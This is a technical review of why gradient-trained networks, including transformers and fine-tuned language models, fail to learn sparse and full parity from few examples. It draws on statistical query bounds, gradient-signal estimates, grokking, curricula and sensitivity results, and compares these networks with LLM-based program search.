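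### What a gradient reveals about a parity

Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. At least one position belongs to one hidden set but not the other, and flipping the bit there changes one parity's label but not the other's. This flip divides all 2^100 strings into pairs, and the two parities agree on exactly one string in each pair.

A guess with nine of the ten positions right scores 50%, the same as a guess with none right. Under most other rules, a partly correct guess scores better than chance. If the label were the majority among eleven hidden bits, for example, any one of those bits would predict it 62% of the time, and each further bit would improve the prediction, so a learner could find the positions one at a time. With parity, its accuracy stays at 50% until it has all ten.

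The same fact limits how much information gradients contain about the hidden set. For a weight w, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss on an example is (p − y)·g(x), where p is the predicted probability, y is the label and g(x) is the rate at which the network's output z changes with w. The average of p·g(x) over all inputs does not involve the labels, so it is the same for every hidden set. Only the average of y·g(x) depends on the hidden set, through the correlation between g and the parity.

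No function g can correlate strongly with many parities at once. If the labels are +1 and −1 and g has a mean square of 1, the squares of its correlations with all 2^100 parities add up to 1, just as the squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 do (Parseval's identity). There are N = 1.7 × 10^13 possible hidden sets. The average squared correlation with their parities is at most 1/N, so a typical correlation is at most 1/√N, or about 2.4 × 10^(−7).

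A finite sample also contains accidental correlations, typically of size 1/√m for m examples, which is 7% for 200 examples and 0.3% for 100,000. Even with 100,000 examples, the accidental part of a typical derivative is about 13,000 times larger than the part due to the rule. Gradient training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the sample, so it fits almost entirely accidental correlations. A network with a billion weights can combine enough of them to fit every training label, after which training nearly stops.

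This argument holds for any weights as long as the hidden set is random, so it also covers the fine-tuned models. Training on text and code changes the functions g, but the squares of their correlations still add up to 1, and text written before the experiment cannot have favoured the ten positions that the researchers drew at random.

For three hidden positions, N is only 161,700 and 1/√N is 0.25%. At 200 examples, accidental correlations are nearly 30 times larger than this, which is consistent with the near-chance scores. At 100,000 examples, they would be about equal to 1/√N. Gradient training therefore had its best chance in the run that Singhal and colleagues left out.

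Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved a version of this argument for a random parity over any subset of d bits. They showed that the variance of the exact gradient across possible targets is at most G²/2^d, where G measures the size of the network's derivatives. At 30 bits this is about a billionth of G², so the gradient is almost the same whichever parity is correct.

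### Learning from averages alone

The statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced to study learning from noisy labels, extends this reasoning to a whole class of learners. A learner in this model chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ, and receives a number within τ of the average of q over the data distribution. It never sees individual examples. A query can estimate, for instance, how often bit 7 equals the label. Anyone with access to examples can answer a query by averaging q over roughly 1/τ² of them.

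Zhao explains why parity is hard for these learners when each query measures the correlation between the label and some function of the input. By Parseval's identity, that function can have a correlation of τ or more with at most 1/τ² parities. If the true parity is not one of these, zero is an acceptable answer, and the learner has ruled out at most 1/τ² candidates. It therefore needs about Nτ² queries to check all N candidates. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, state the general result for k positions out of n and conclude that statistical query learners cannot do much better than trying every set of k positions.

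Solving linear equations is not a statistical query method, because it uses the exact label of each individual string.

*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, a survey (Reyzin, 2020), gives an explicit lower bound of (dτ² − 1)/2 queries, where τ is the tolerance and d is the statistical query dimension. This dimension is roughly the number of rules in the class that are almost uncorrelated with one another. For parities over ten positions, d is N. A batch of 256 examples, the size used for BLOOM-75M, determines an average to within about 1/16. At that tolerance, the bound is 34 billion queries.

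A training run can exceed this bound because it computes so many averages. In each of its roughly 391,000 updates, BLOOM-75M computed one averaged derivative for each of its 75 million weights, for a total of 29 trillion averages, nearly 900 times the bound. Most of them were surely redundant, since nobody designed the network to test different hidden sets with different weights. But this redundancy is a property of ordinary networks, and counting queries can't establish it.

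### A lower bound on examples

Singhal and colleagues prove a bound on the number of examples instead. Their model of gradient training updates one weight at a time, draws fresh examples for every update, and rounds each example's derivative to b bits. If this procedure reaches an error of 25% or less with probability at least 5/6, whatever the hidden set, then the total number of examples it uses must be at least on the order of

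√N / 2^b.

The proof converts the training run into a statistical query algorithm. A derivative rounded to b bits is the answer to b yes-or-no questions about one fresh example. Feldman, Perkins and Vempala proved that about q·2^b statistical queries can replace the answers from q examples, with each query as accurate as an average over about q·2^b examples.

Next, the proof turns learning into a test of whether the labels follow a hidden parity or come from coin tosses. One additional query measures how often the learned rule matches the label, which is at least 75% of the time for a parity that the procedure has learned and 50% for coin tosses. But because different parities are uncorrelated, any such test needs about N/t queries if each is as accurate as an average over t examples. With t equal to q·2^b, this means q·2^b must be at least about N/(q·2^b), so (q·2^b)² must be at least about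 N. Taking the square root and dividing by 2^b gives the bound.

Without the unknown constant factor, the bound has these values at 100 bits:

| Bits per derivative | Three hidden positions | Ten hidden positions | Any subset of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 2.1 million | 5.6 × 10^14 |
| 5 | 13 | 130,000 | 3.5 × 10^13 |
| 8 | 2 | 16,000 | 4.4 × 10^12 |
| 16 | less than 1 | 63 | 1.7 × 10^10 |

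The square root of N is about 4.2 million for ten positions, which would explain why 100,000 examples were too few. But the fine-tuning runs used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and at 16 bits the bound drops to 63 examples, fewer than the 200 the networks had. The bound exceeds 200 only at 14 bits of precision or fewer, and 100,000 only at five or fewer. The bound is strong for parities over arbitrary subsets, but it gives almost no information about the sparse parities in the experiment.

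The procedure in the proof also differs from the training runs in how much information about an example each step can convey. A single derivative rounded to 16 bits cannot convey a whole example, which consists of 100 input bits and a label. The networks in the experiment updated all their weights at every step, and a billion derivatives can easily convey 101 bits. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that gradient training on single examples fails to learn random parities if it updates far fewer than n/log n weights per step and stores each weight with limited precision. If it can update a number of weights proportional to n, a suitable network can learn them.

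The √N/2^b bound also assumes fresh data, but the main networks saw each example 200 times. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds that reusing data reduces the number of examples needed to learn single-index targets, which depend on the input through one weighted sum. The proof of the bound does not rule out a similar reduction for parity.

A shortage of memory can't explain the failure either. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) proves that learning parity on n-bit strings in two passes through the data takes on the order of n² bits of memory or exponentially many examples. For 100-bit strings, n² is 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte. At 16 bits per weight, a network with 1.7 billion weights has 27 billion bits. The sample contains enough information to determine the answer, and the network's perfect training score shows that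 it retained a great deal about the sample, but it had no procedure for combining what it had stored.

### Gradient training that runs other algorithms

Abbe and Sandon's work contains both limits and a surprising positive result. The limits concern gradient descent with random noise in its updates. With batches of m examples and noise of standard deviation σ, their 2020 paper bounds the accuracy by

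1/2 + (J/σ)·(1/m + 1/N)^(1/4)

for sparse parities. J is the total length of the gradient steps that the same network would take, on average, if the labels were random. For enormous batches the last factor is about 0.0005, so even a J several hundred times larger than σ leaves accuracy below 75%. For batches of 20 the factor is 0.47, because 1/m is much larger than 1/N, and the theorem is useless unless the noise is comparable to J. Small batches escape the bound because averaging over many examples cancels out the details of each one, while a small batch preserves them.

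They illustrated the earlier version of the theory with an experiment on images of a 13-by-13 grid, in which each square was black with probability one half. The label was the parity of the number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units learned its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Singhal and colleagues' runs showed the same pattern, but again the theorems do not cover the training procedure, which added no noise.

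Gradient training on one example at a time can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, provided the network has specially chosen starting weights. These weights do not depend on the rule to be learned. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) ext

ends this result to batches. The outcome depends on the batch size b (here a number of examples, not of bits) relative to ρ, the rounding error in the averaged gradient. If bρ is less than 1/8, gradient training can imitate any learner that uses individual examples. If bρ² is larger than a constant times the logarithm of the number of steps times the number of weights, gradient training is no more powerful than statistical queries.

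The proof shows how to recover a single example from averages over a batch. Suppose the batch has 20 examples and the network is built so that one derivative is the fraction of them whose first bit is 1. The true fraction is a multiple of 1/20, so if the derivative's rounding error is small enough, the nearest multiple gives the exact count. The procedure then picks 0 or 1 as the first bit, each with probability proportional to its count, and looks in a new batch at only the examples that begin with that bit. It keeps extending the prefix this way until only one example in a batch matches. The derivatives for the remaining positions then give that example's other bits and its label.

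Once a network can extract examples, it can store them in some of its weights and use its other units as the circuits of a computer. If those circuits solve linear equations mod 2, the network learns parity using only ordinary gradient steps.

For batches of 20, ρ must be below 1/160, a modest precision that eight bits provide. The opposite condition, under which gradient training is only as powerful as statistical queries, cannot hold for the main networks unless the unknown constant is small. These networks made 2,000 updates to as many as 1.7 billion weights. The natural logarithm of the product is about 29, while bρ² is at most 20.

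By the formula in the proof, extracting 100 examples of 100 bits from fresh batches with a 10% failure probability takes about a million batches, or 20 million examples if each batch has 20. But Abbe and colleagues prove a similar theorem for gradient descent that uses the whole training set at every step, where the network needs only as many examples as the algorithm it imitates. With 200 examples, ρ must be below 1/1,600, which takes 11 bits of precision. So there is a network that gradient descent could train to solve the ten-position task from the 200 examples that Singhal and colleagues used.

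People would build such a network only to prove a theorem. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the architecture "extremely unnatural", since its designer has to put the solution method into the starting weights. A standard transformer starts with no circuit for solving equations, and training on labelled strings alone provides almost no gradient signal for developing one.

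### How far the theory explains the failure

No theorem shows that statistical query lower bounds apply to every natural algorithm, including SGD, so Barzilai and Shamir call the connection "merely a heuristic". Singhal and colleagues therefore overstate this connection when they write that the bounds "transfer directly to SGD". Barzilai and Shamir also give a problem where the statistical query calculation wrongly suggests that the number of examples must grow as a power of the dimension d. SGD easily learns the rule from a number proportional to log d.

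A random parity correlates only weakly with any fixed function. This explains why knowing only some of the positions does not improve predictions, why a typical derivative contains almost no information about the rule, and why the fine-tuned models did no better than those that started from random weights. It also explains why a larger sample can leave the test score unchanged while the training score stays near 100%. However, it cannot be used to predict how many examples an ordinary transformer would need to start succeeding, and gradient training does learn sparse parities in some easier settings.

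The statement most relevant to the experiment is a conjecture that Abbe and Sandon made in 2020, having stated the same idea as a claim in 2018. They conjecture that gradient training will fail in any reasonable number of steps, even without added noise, if the average squared correlation between the target and the output of a randomly initialised network falls faster than any power of 1/n as the string length n grows. But the conjecture concerns families of rules that get harder as n grows, such as parities over half of the positions. If the number of hidden positions stays at ten, N grows only like n^10, and the task is learnable in principle under their theorem for noisy gradient descent. At n = 100, this is consistent with needing anywhere from a few thousand to many trillions of examples, and only experiments can narrow that range.

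## Gradient-trained networks that do learn parity

Ordinary networks can learn sparse parities by gradient training if the hidden set is small and new examples keep coming. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, by Barak and colleagues, showed this for many kinds of small network, using parities over two, three or four of 10, 20 or 30 positions. The networks included single units with a wave-shaped response and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 units. Each unit in an MLP's hidden layer applies a fixed curve to a weighted sum of all the inputs. Every training step used a new batch of random strings, so there was no fixed sample to memorise.

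Fifteen network designs learned parity with every tested combination of problem size, batch size (from 1 to 1,024), starting weights and loss function. For each combination, at least a fifth of 25 attempts reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test strings within 100,000 steps at one or more of four learning rates. Single-block transformers also learned parity, but less reliably, and they needed batches of at least 16 and Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based.

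The number of training steps grew roughly as a power of the string length n, with an exponent proportional to the number of hidden positions k. This is close to the n^k scaling of the statistical query bound, though the exponent was larger for longer strings. In a separate experiment, a four-layer network learned parity over seven of 30 positions within 500,000 steps of 32 examples each, or at most 16 million examples. There are about two million possible sets of seven positions.

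### Progress before the accuracy moves

In most of these runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject the explanation that the network was guessing hidden sets at random until one worked, although the curves look that way. A random guesser is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, yet none of a million training runs succeeded near the start. Runs that began from the same weights took similar times even when they saw different examples. Training time also levelled off as the networks grew to three million units, whereas a thousand times as many units searching independently should find the answer far sooner.

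The weights on the hidden positions grew steadily the whole time the loss was flat, and the loss began to fall only once they exceeded the weights on the irrelevant positions.

The networks still learned parity over three positions out of 50 when the experimenters flipped 49% of the training labels at random. That much noise would make Gaussian elimination useless, so the networks were not solving linear equations either. Averaging over many examples works despite such noise.

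### The signal in the gradient

We can calculate why those weights grow. If each bit is written as +1 for a zero and −1 for a one, the parity y is the product of the k hidden bits. Suppose a single unit has weights that are all 1, and outputs the sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. If training rewards agreement between the output and y, the derivative for the weight on position i is, up to its sign, the average of y·x_i over all strings, counting strings with a negative sum as 0.

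Multiplying y by x_i gives a product of k − 1 bits if position i is hidden, since x_i² = 1, and a product of k + 1 bits if it is irrelevant. Whether the sum is positive correlates slightly with either product, but less with the longer one. For two hidden positions out of five, the derivative has size 3/16 at the hidden positions and 1/16 elsewhere. For even k and odd n, the ratio of the hidden size to the irrelevant size is (n − k)/(k − 1). This is about 10 for ten hidden positions out of 101, so the gradient distinguishes the hidden positions even though no partial guess improves the accuracy.

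The difficulty is the size of the signal. The exact formula in the paper's appendix gives the derivative at a hidden position, and a finite batch adds sampling noise that shrinks with the square root of its size. For strings of about 100 bits:

| Hidden positions | Size of the derivative | Examples before the noise shrinks to that size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 300 |
| 3 | 0.0024 | 27,000 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 3 million |
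| 6 | 0.000012 | 3 billion |
| 10 | 0.00000005 | 2 × 10^14 |

The row for three positions assumes a unit that responds only when its sum is at least one standard deviation above zero, because the signal vanishes at a threshold of zero when k is odd. Reliably identifying the hidden positions among 100 takes perhaps ten to twenty times more examples than the table gives. That is a few hundred thousand examples for three positions, which are easy to generate, and thousands of trillions for ten. The largest run by Singhal and colleagues used 100,000 distinct examples, repeated for a total of 100 million presentations.

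This narrows the range that the lower bounds left open, but it is an estimate for one unit at its starting weights. Training moves the weights, which can strengthen the signal. In Barak and colleagues' experiments with sinusoidal units, the gap between hidden and irrelevant positions widened during training. They also suspect that the changing weights are why their scaling got worse on longer strings, since gradients taken at different weights add up less neatly than gradients taken at the same weights.

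### Sign-gradient training and wider networks

In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) changed the update rule so that each weight moves by a fixed amount in the direction of its derivative's sign, or not at all if the derivative is below a threshold. Every weight also decays towards zero at each step. The weights start at +1 or −1. In about half of the units, the gradient update exactly balances the decay at the hidden positions, so those weights do not change, while all the others shrink. After on the order of k log n steps, the remaining network is close to one that computes the parity.

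Getting the signs right takes a batch of about n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Each example gives a derivative for each of n inputs, so this amounts to about n^k queries, which matches the statistical query bound. Kou and colleagues describe the method as the first gradient-based one to match it for general k.

But the match is between growth rates. The theorem applies only to networks with more than 5^k units, and the string length n must exceed the square of a logarithm that depends on the number of units. With ten hidden positions this square is above 300, so the theorem does not cover strings of 100 bits. Comparing signal with noise directly, as in the table above, gives about 2 × 10^14 examples for ten positions here too, and about 7,500 for three. The network's units also raise their input to the power k, so its designer must know how many positions are hidden. Neither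 LLM-PV nor the transformers received this information.

A much larger network can get by with fewer examples. Kou and colleagues compare their result with earlier ones, and the dependence on n and k looks like this, without logarithms and constants:

| Result | Units | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues (2022) | 2^k | n^(k+1) | n |
| Edelman and colleagues (2024) | (n/s)^k | (s/k)^(k−1)·n² | constant |
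| Suzuki and colleagues (2023) | e^n | n | e^n |
| Kou and colleagues (2024) | 2^k | n^(k−1) | log n |

In the second row, each unit starts with connections to only s of the inputs. If s is 20, about one random unit in 94 million covers all ten hidden positions out of 100. For a unit that does cover them, the task is a parity over ten positions out of 20. The signal is then about 0.00015, and the noise shrinks to that size after some 23 million examples. So a very wide and deliberately sparse network may be able to learn a parity over ten positions out of 100, though it would still need about 100,000 times as many examples as LLM-PV used. The third row needs only on the order of n examples, but at 100 bits e^n is about 10^43.

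### Reused examples and grokking

Reusing a fixed sample adds computation but no information, so of the changes that help, it keeps the comparison with program search fairest. Barak and colleagues tested it on an MLP with 100 hidden units, training in batches of 32 and varying the sample size and weight decay. Training and test accuracy rose together when the sample was large, and the network never learned the rule when it was very small. At intermediate sizes, the network first memorised the sample and much later began to label new strings correctly. Stronger weight decay let it learn the rule from fewer examples, but too much made training fail altogether.

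This delayed success is called grokking. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in networks trained on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder. *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (2025) recounts how Nanda and co-workers later analysed a transformer that had learned modular addition and found that its solution used waves of different frequencies. So a network can go from storing answers to computing them without new data.

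Recent explanations centre on weight decay. According to *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), a network that has memorised its sample has larger weights than one that computes the rule. After memorisation, weight decay shrinks the weights by a constant fraction per step until the smaller solution replaces the memorised one. The delay between memorising the sample and learning the rule should therefore grow with the logarithm of the ratio between the two solutions' weight sizes. In the paper's experiments, all 20 runs on modular multiplication learned the rule after memorising the sample. Modulo 97, the delay was about 3.5 times as long for multiplication as for addition, consistent with multiplication's larger ratio.

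The same paper found no delay in generalisation on parity. In 15 runs on the parity of three positions out of 20, 30 or 40, an MLP reached more than 95% accuracy on new strings at the same time as it fitted the training set. The paper cites this as evidence for its theory, which predicts a delay only where memorising takes much larger weights. Sample size could also explain the result, since Barak and colleagues saw the delay disappear on large samples.

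*Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) describes the transition as a kind of compression, because measures of the network's complexity fall when its test accuracy rises. This fits the weight-decay account, but the paper presents it as a hypothesis about transformers, not a proof about SGD. Parity is a convenient test for such ideas because, as *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) points out, a network can fit the sample without isolating the few positions that matter. However, the problems tend to be small. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), for instance, uses three positions out of 40.

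### Whether 200 to 1,000 passes were enough

Singhal and colleagues cite grokking as related work, but their runs may have been too short to show it. The transformers they trained from scratch took only 2,000 steps over 200 passes through the data. Grokking can take far longer. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), a transformer learning to combine facts needed about 100,000 steps just to fit its training data.

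The learning rate matters as much as the number of updates, because AdamW shrinks each weight at every step by the learning rate times the weight-decay setting. The default setting in PyTorch, a common software library, is 0.01, while the grokking runs in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* used 1. Weight decay alone would have shrunk the weights in the comparison experiment by these amounts:

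| Runs | Updates | Shrinkage at 0.01 | Shrinkage at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers from scratch, 200 examples | 2,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned models, 200 examples | 10,000 | 10% to 26% | nearly 100% |
| BLOOM-75M, 100,000 examples | 391,000 | 4% | 98% |

The transformers trained from scratch could not have grokked by this route at either setting, because their training stopped soon after memorisation, with the weights almost unchanged in size. Whether the other two rows properly test this route depends on the setting.

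A longer run would probably still have failed on parity over ten hidden positions. At 200 examples the noise in a derivative is about a million times larger than the signal, so training would have to reach the right ten positions almost entirely through weight decay. For three positions the noise is only about twelve times larger. A fair attempt would train on three-position parity for hundreds of thousands of updates, with strong weight decay and a higher learning rate. The single-block transformers that learned parity in Barak and colleagues' experiments used rates 30 to 50 times higher than the 10^(−5) used in the from-scratch runs. The only parity in the learning-rate sweep was the one over ten positions. The near-chance scores on three-position parity are therefore weak evidence about what gradient training can do with 200 examples.

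### Starting with strings that contain few ones

Unbalanced inputs make parity's hidden positions detectable from individual bits. If each bit is a one with probability 5%, the hidden bits are usually all zero. When one of them is a one, it is often the only one, so it changes the label by itself. With ten hidden positions, the label is 1 in 69% of strings that have a one at a given hidden position, compared with 33% of strings that have a one at a given irrelevant position. With balanced strings, both figures are 50%.

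A learner can now find each hidden position separately. In 2,000 such strings, each position holds a one about 100 times, enough to measure these percentages to within about five points. A gradient contains the same averages, so it identifies the hidden positions. The network then trains on balanced strings to learn how to treat strings in which several hidden bits are ones. This progression from easier to harder examples is called a curriculum.

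Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) analysed this procedure in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*. According to Kou and colleagues' summary, gradient training with a curriculum needs a number of examples that grows only in proportion to n, provided the data contain both sparse and dense strings. Abbe and colleagues also report experiments in which networks learned faster when the sparse strings came first. Daniely and Malach had earlier proved that gradient training can learn parities under another helpful distribution. Barak and colleagues describe its inputs as leaking information about which bits matter.

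Ordering the examples in the comparison experiment by their number of ones would not have had this effect. The benefit comes from sparser strings than the experiment supplied, since the sparsest of 200 balanced strings of 100 bits typically has about 36 ones. Someone who can choose the strings can also solve the problem without a network, because the label of a string with a single one shows whether that position is hidden, and 100 such strings, one for each position, identify all the hidden positions. A network that learned parity from a curriculum of sparse strings would therefore be solving an easier problem than LLM-PV did.

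### Labels for the intermediate steps

The last change keeps the strings as they are and adds labels. Suppose the hidden positions are 2, 3 and 5 out of six, and the string is 111010. Its ordinary label is 1, because all three hidden bits are ones. A running parity goes through the string from left to right and records the parity of the hidden bits so far:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
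| Bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Running parity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry depends on at most two bits, the previous entry and the current input. The entry stays the same at an irrelevant position and changes at a hidden position if the input is a one. This replaces one rule about the whole string with six rules of at most four cases each, and a network can learn each rule from its own label. Even if the network had to find the two relevant inputs among 100, the task would fall in the first row of the table of signals, where a few hundred examples reduce the noise to the size of the signal.

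The extra labels also provide much more information than the final label alone, which gives a single equation. In this string the running parity does not change at position 1, although the bit there is a one, so position 1 is irrelevant. It changes at positions 2, 3 and 5, so these are hidden. This one string therefore settles four of the six positions. At 100 bits, 14 random strings with their running parities settle every position with a probability above 99%, because each position almost certainly holds a one in at least one string.

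Several theoretical papers show that networks can exploit such labels. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) studied a recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time. They proved that problems gradient training cannot otherwise learn become learnable when the training data include the results of simple sub-tasks, each depending on only a few earlier results. Kim and Suzuki (2024) extended the analysis to a one-layer transformer in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, showing that it learns parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct intermediate parities at every step. In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, Wen and colleagues (2024) found in theory and experiments that transformers need far fewer examples when they learn to write out the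 steps, even where the same transformer could represent the answer without them. They attribute this to each step depending on only a few earlier symbols.

These results do not show how to solve the original task, because writing the intermediate labels requires already knowing the hidden positions. Letting a network write out steps without such labels gives it more computation, but its only feedback is still whether the final answer was right. LLM-PV received no intermediate labels either. Its proposer worked in steps to search for the rule, rather than to apply a known rule to one string.

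## Full parity: failure on a single fixed rule

In the full parity task, the label is the parity of all 100 bits, so there are no hidden positions to find. The eight-character Python expression sum(x)%2 computes it. A companion task uses only the first 50 bits. Transformers trained on 200 examples scored close to chance on both tasks. Several language models wrote the correct program for full parity without running any code.

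| Learner, on strings of 100 bits | All 100 bits | First 50 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Three transformers from scratch | 49.3% to 52.2% | 48.6% to 50.6% |
| Three fine-tuned language models | 50.4% to 51.2% | 50.2% to 51.3% |
| GPT-5-Thinking predicting labels, no tools | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-5-Thinking predicting labels, with tools | 99% | 88% |
| LLM-PV with Qwen3-30B, no tools | 50.4% | 49.6% |
| LLM-PV with DeepSeek-Coder-33B, no tools | 100% | 50.9% |
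| LLM-PV with OLMo-3-32B, no tools | 100% | 50.5% |
| LLM-PV with GPT-5-Thinking, no tools | 100% | 51.1% |
| LLM-PV with GPT-5-Thinking and tools | 100% | 100% |

The lower bounds for hidden positions don't explain the failure on full parity, because they apply to a learner that must succeed on every rule in a large class, and full parity is a single rule. With N = 1, the bound of √N/2^b falls below one example, and a designer could start the network with weights that already compute parity.

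First-half parity is also a single fixed rule. But to a network that starts with random weights and treats all positions alike, the first 50 positions are no different from any other 50, and there are about 10^29 ways to choose 50 of the 100. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) explains that the known hardness result for large batches covers parities in which the numbers of relevant and irrelevant positions both grow with the length of the string. That result does not cover full parity, which stays the same when the bits are reordered.

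The 200 examples also contain enough information to predict parity accurately. Parity depends only on the number of ones, and a random string of 100 bits nearly always has between 35 and 65 of them. A table that recorded the label for each number of ones in the examples would cover about 98% of new strings. With guesses for the rest, it would score about 99% without using any rule about odd and even numbers.

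The networks may have used the number of ones more crudely. Their best score on full parity was 56.3% at 20 bits and 52.2% at 100 bits, both too high to be luck on 10,000 test strings. The rule "even if at most half of the bits are ones, otherwise odd" scores 58.8% at 20 bits and 54.0% at 100, because it gets every string with exactly half ones right and half of the other strings. A network that had learned a rough version of this rule would get scores close to those observed.

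### Familiar rules

DeepSeek-Coder-33B could write down the rule but not apply it. When Singhal and colleagues asked it to label 100 strings without tools, it got 43 right, which is consistent with guessing. When they asked it for a program, again without tools and with half as many examples in the prompt, one of at most five attempts scored 100%. To label a string directly, the model has to count up to 100 ones without error. To write the program, it only has to produce eight characters, and the Python interpreter does the counting.

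Full parity is a textbook exercise, so a proposer can suggest it without studying the data. First-half parity, sum(x[:50])%2, is only five characters longer, but none of the four proposers found it without tools, though three found full parity. Trying full parity first doesn't help, because the two rules agree on exactly half of all strings. The proposer has to think of the first half or search for it. The search is easy with code execution, because a script can test all 5,050 unbroken stretches of the string almost instantly.

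GPT-5-Thinking's 51.1% could be partly bad luck, however. The same model without tools got 66% when it predicted first-half labels directly, which is what it would score if it found the rule in 32% of its attempts and guessed in the rest. At that rate, five independent proposals would all fail about 15% of the time. The direct predictions also used 200 examples, while the proposals used 100. The pattern across the proposers is therefore stronger evidence for familiarity than this one score.

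### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a rule at a string is the number of single-bit flips that change the label. For full parity it is 100 at every string, the highest possible value. For a rule that reads only the first bit, it is 1. If the labels came from coin tosses, about half of all flips would change the label, so the average would be about 50.

A learner biased towards insensitive rules tends to give similar strings the same label. The 200 training strings can't directly correct this bias, because even the closest pair typically differs in about 30 places, and no pair isolates the effect of a single flip.

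Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, looked for such a preference in untrained networks. They drew random weights for transformers and LSTMs (recurrent networks that carry a memory forward as they read) and estimated the sensitivity of the resulting functions, mostly on 20-bit strings. When the weights came from a wide range, the transformers' functions were far less sensitive than the LSTMs'. With the smaller initial weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was lower.

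The researchers trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with coin-toss labels until they fitted every label. Sensitivity rose in both, but the transformers still ended with less sensitive functions. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) attributes another weakness to the same bias. When noise corrupts the input bits, transformers fail to learn some Boolean functions that a learner biased towards high sensitivity could in principle learn.

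The most telling experiment compared two parities on 40-bit strings, with 30,000 training examples and extensive tuning:

| Network | Parity of all 40 bits | Parity of four hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | learns the rule easily | fits the training set, near chance on new strings |
| Transformer | struggles even to fit the training set | learns the rule |

Gradient training can therefore learn full parity from final labels alone, at least at this length, if the architecture suits the task. An LSTM only has to remember whether the number of ones so far is odd and update that one bit as it reads. For parity over four hidden positions, it would also have to keep track of where it is in the string. Singhal and colleagues did not test a recurrent network, which is the most obvious missing baseline for full parity. A recurrent network might still fail in their setting, where the strings are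 2.5 times as long and there are 1/150 as many examples.

The low-sensitivity bias does not fully explain these results. Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that it does not directly explain why transformers do well on hidden positions. They also found no such difference between the two architectures at recognising the writer's opinion in datasets of film reviews.

### Why sensitive transformers are fragile

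A transformer uses attention to combine information from different positions by taking weighted averages over the string. In a plain average over 100 positions, each bit has a weight of 1/100, so flipping one bit changes the average only slightly. That flip also reverses the parity, so the network's later steps must amplify the small change enough to reverse the output. They can do this with large weights or through layer normalisation, which divides a set of numbers by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation is tiny, the division greatly magnifies small differences.

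Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that one or the other is unavoidable. For strings of length n and a function f with average sensitivity s(f),

C · E[B²] ≥ s(f)/√(n log n) − H/n.

B measures the amplification by layer normalisation, C is a constant that grows exponentially with the size of the attention weights, and H is the number of attention units per layer. As strings get longer, the right-hand side grows without limit for full parity and shrinks to zero for the first-bit rule.

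Amplification also magnifies errors in the weights. A second theorem concerns a transformer that computes full parity, with outputs of +1 and −1. If its weights are shifted slightly in a random direction, the average squared change in its output on long enough strings is close to 1, however small the shift. The network would make an equally large error by outputting 0 for every string. The correct weights therefore lie in an extremely narrow minimum of the loss, which gradient steps can easily miss. Gradient steps more easily find and stay in flat regions, where the functions have limited sensitivity.

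The experiments support this account. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured the sharpness of the minima they reached. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but stayed orders of magnitude lower for the majority and first-bit rules. In runs on 25-bit parity, the loss fell suddenly as sharpness jumped. They also trained transformers on part of the truth table of random 10-bit functions and had them fill in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and new transformers trained to compute them settled in flatter minima. When the running parity was written out step by step, each step had low sensitivity, and the minima stayed flat even at about 300 bits.

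The theorems suggest an explanation for the result of the comparison experiment but do not prove it. They describe the limit of very long strings, and at 100 bits the right-hand side of the inequality is only about 4.7 for full parity, a bound that moderately large weights easily satisfy. The proofs also cover encoders, in which every position can attend to every other, whereas Singhal and colleagues trained decoders, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. Finally, training can still reach a narrow minimum, and the successful runs at 25 bits leave open how much data or training would suffice at 100.

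### Starting weights that make full parity learnable

Whether gradient training learns full parity can depend on the initial weights. Abbe and colleagues showed that a network with one hidden layer can learn it when each input bit is coded as +1 or −1 and each hidden-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 with equal probability.

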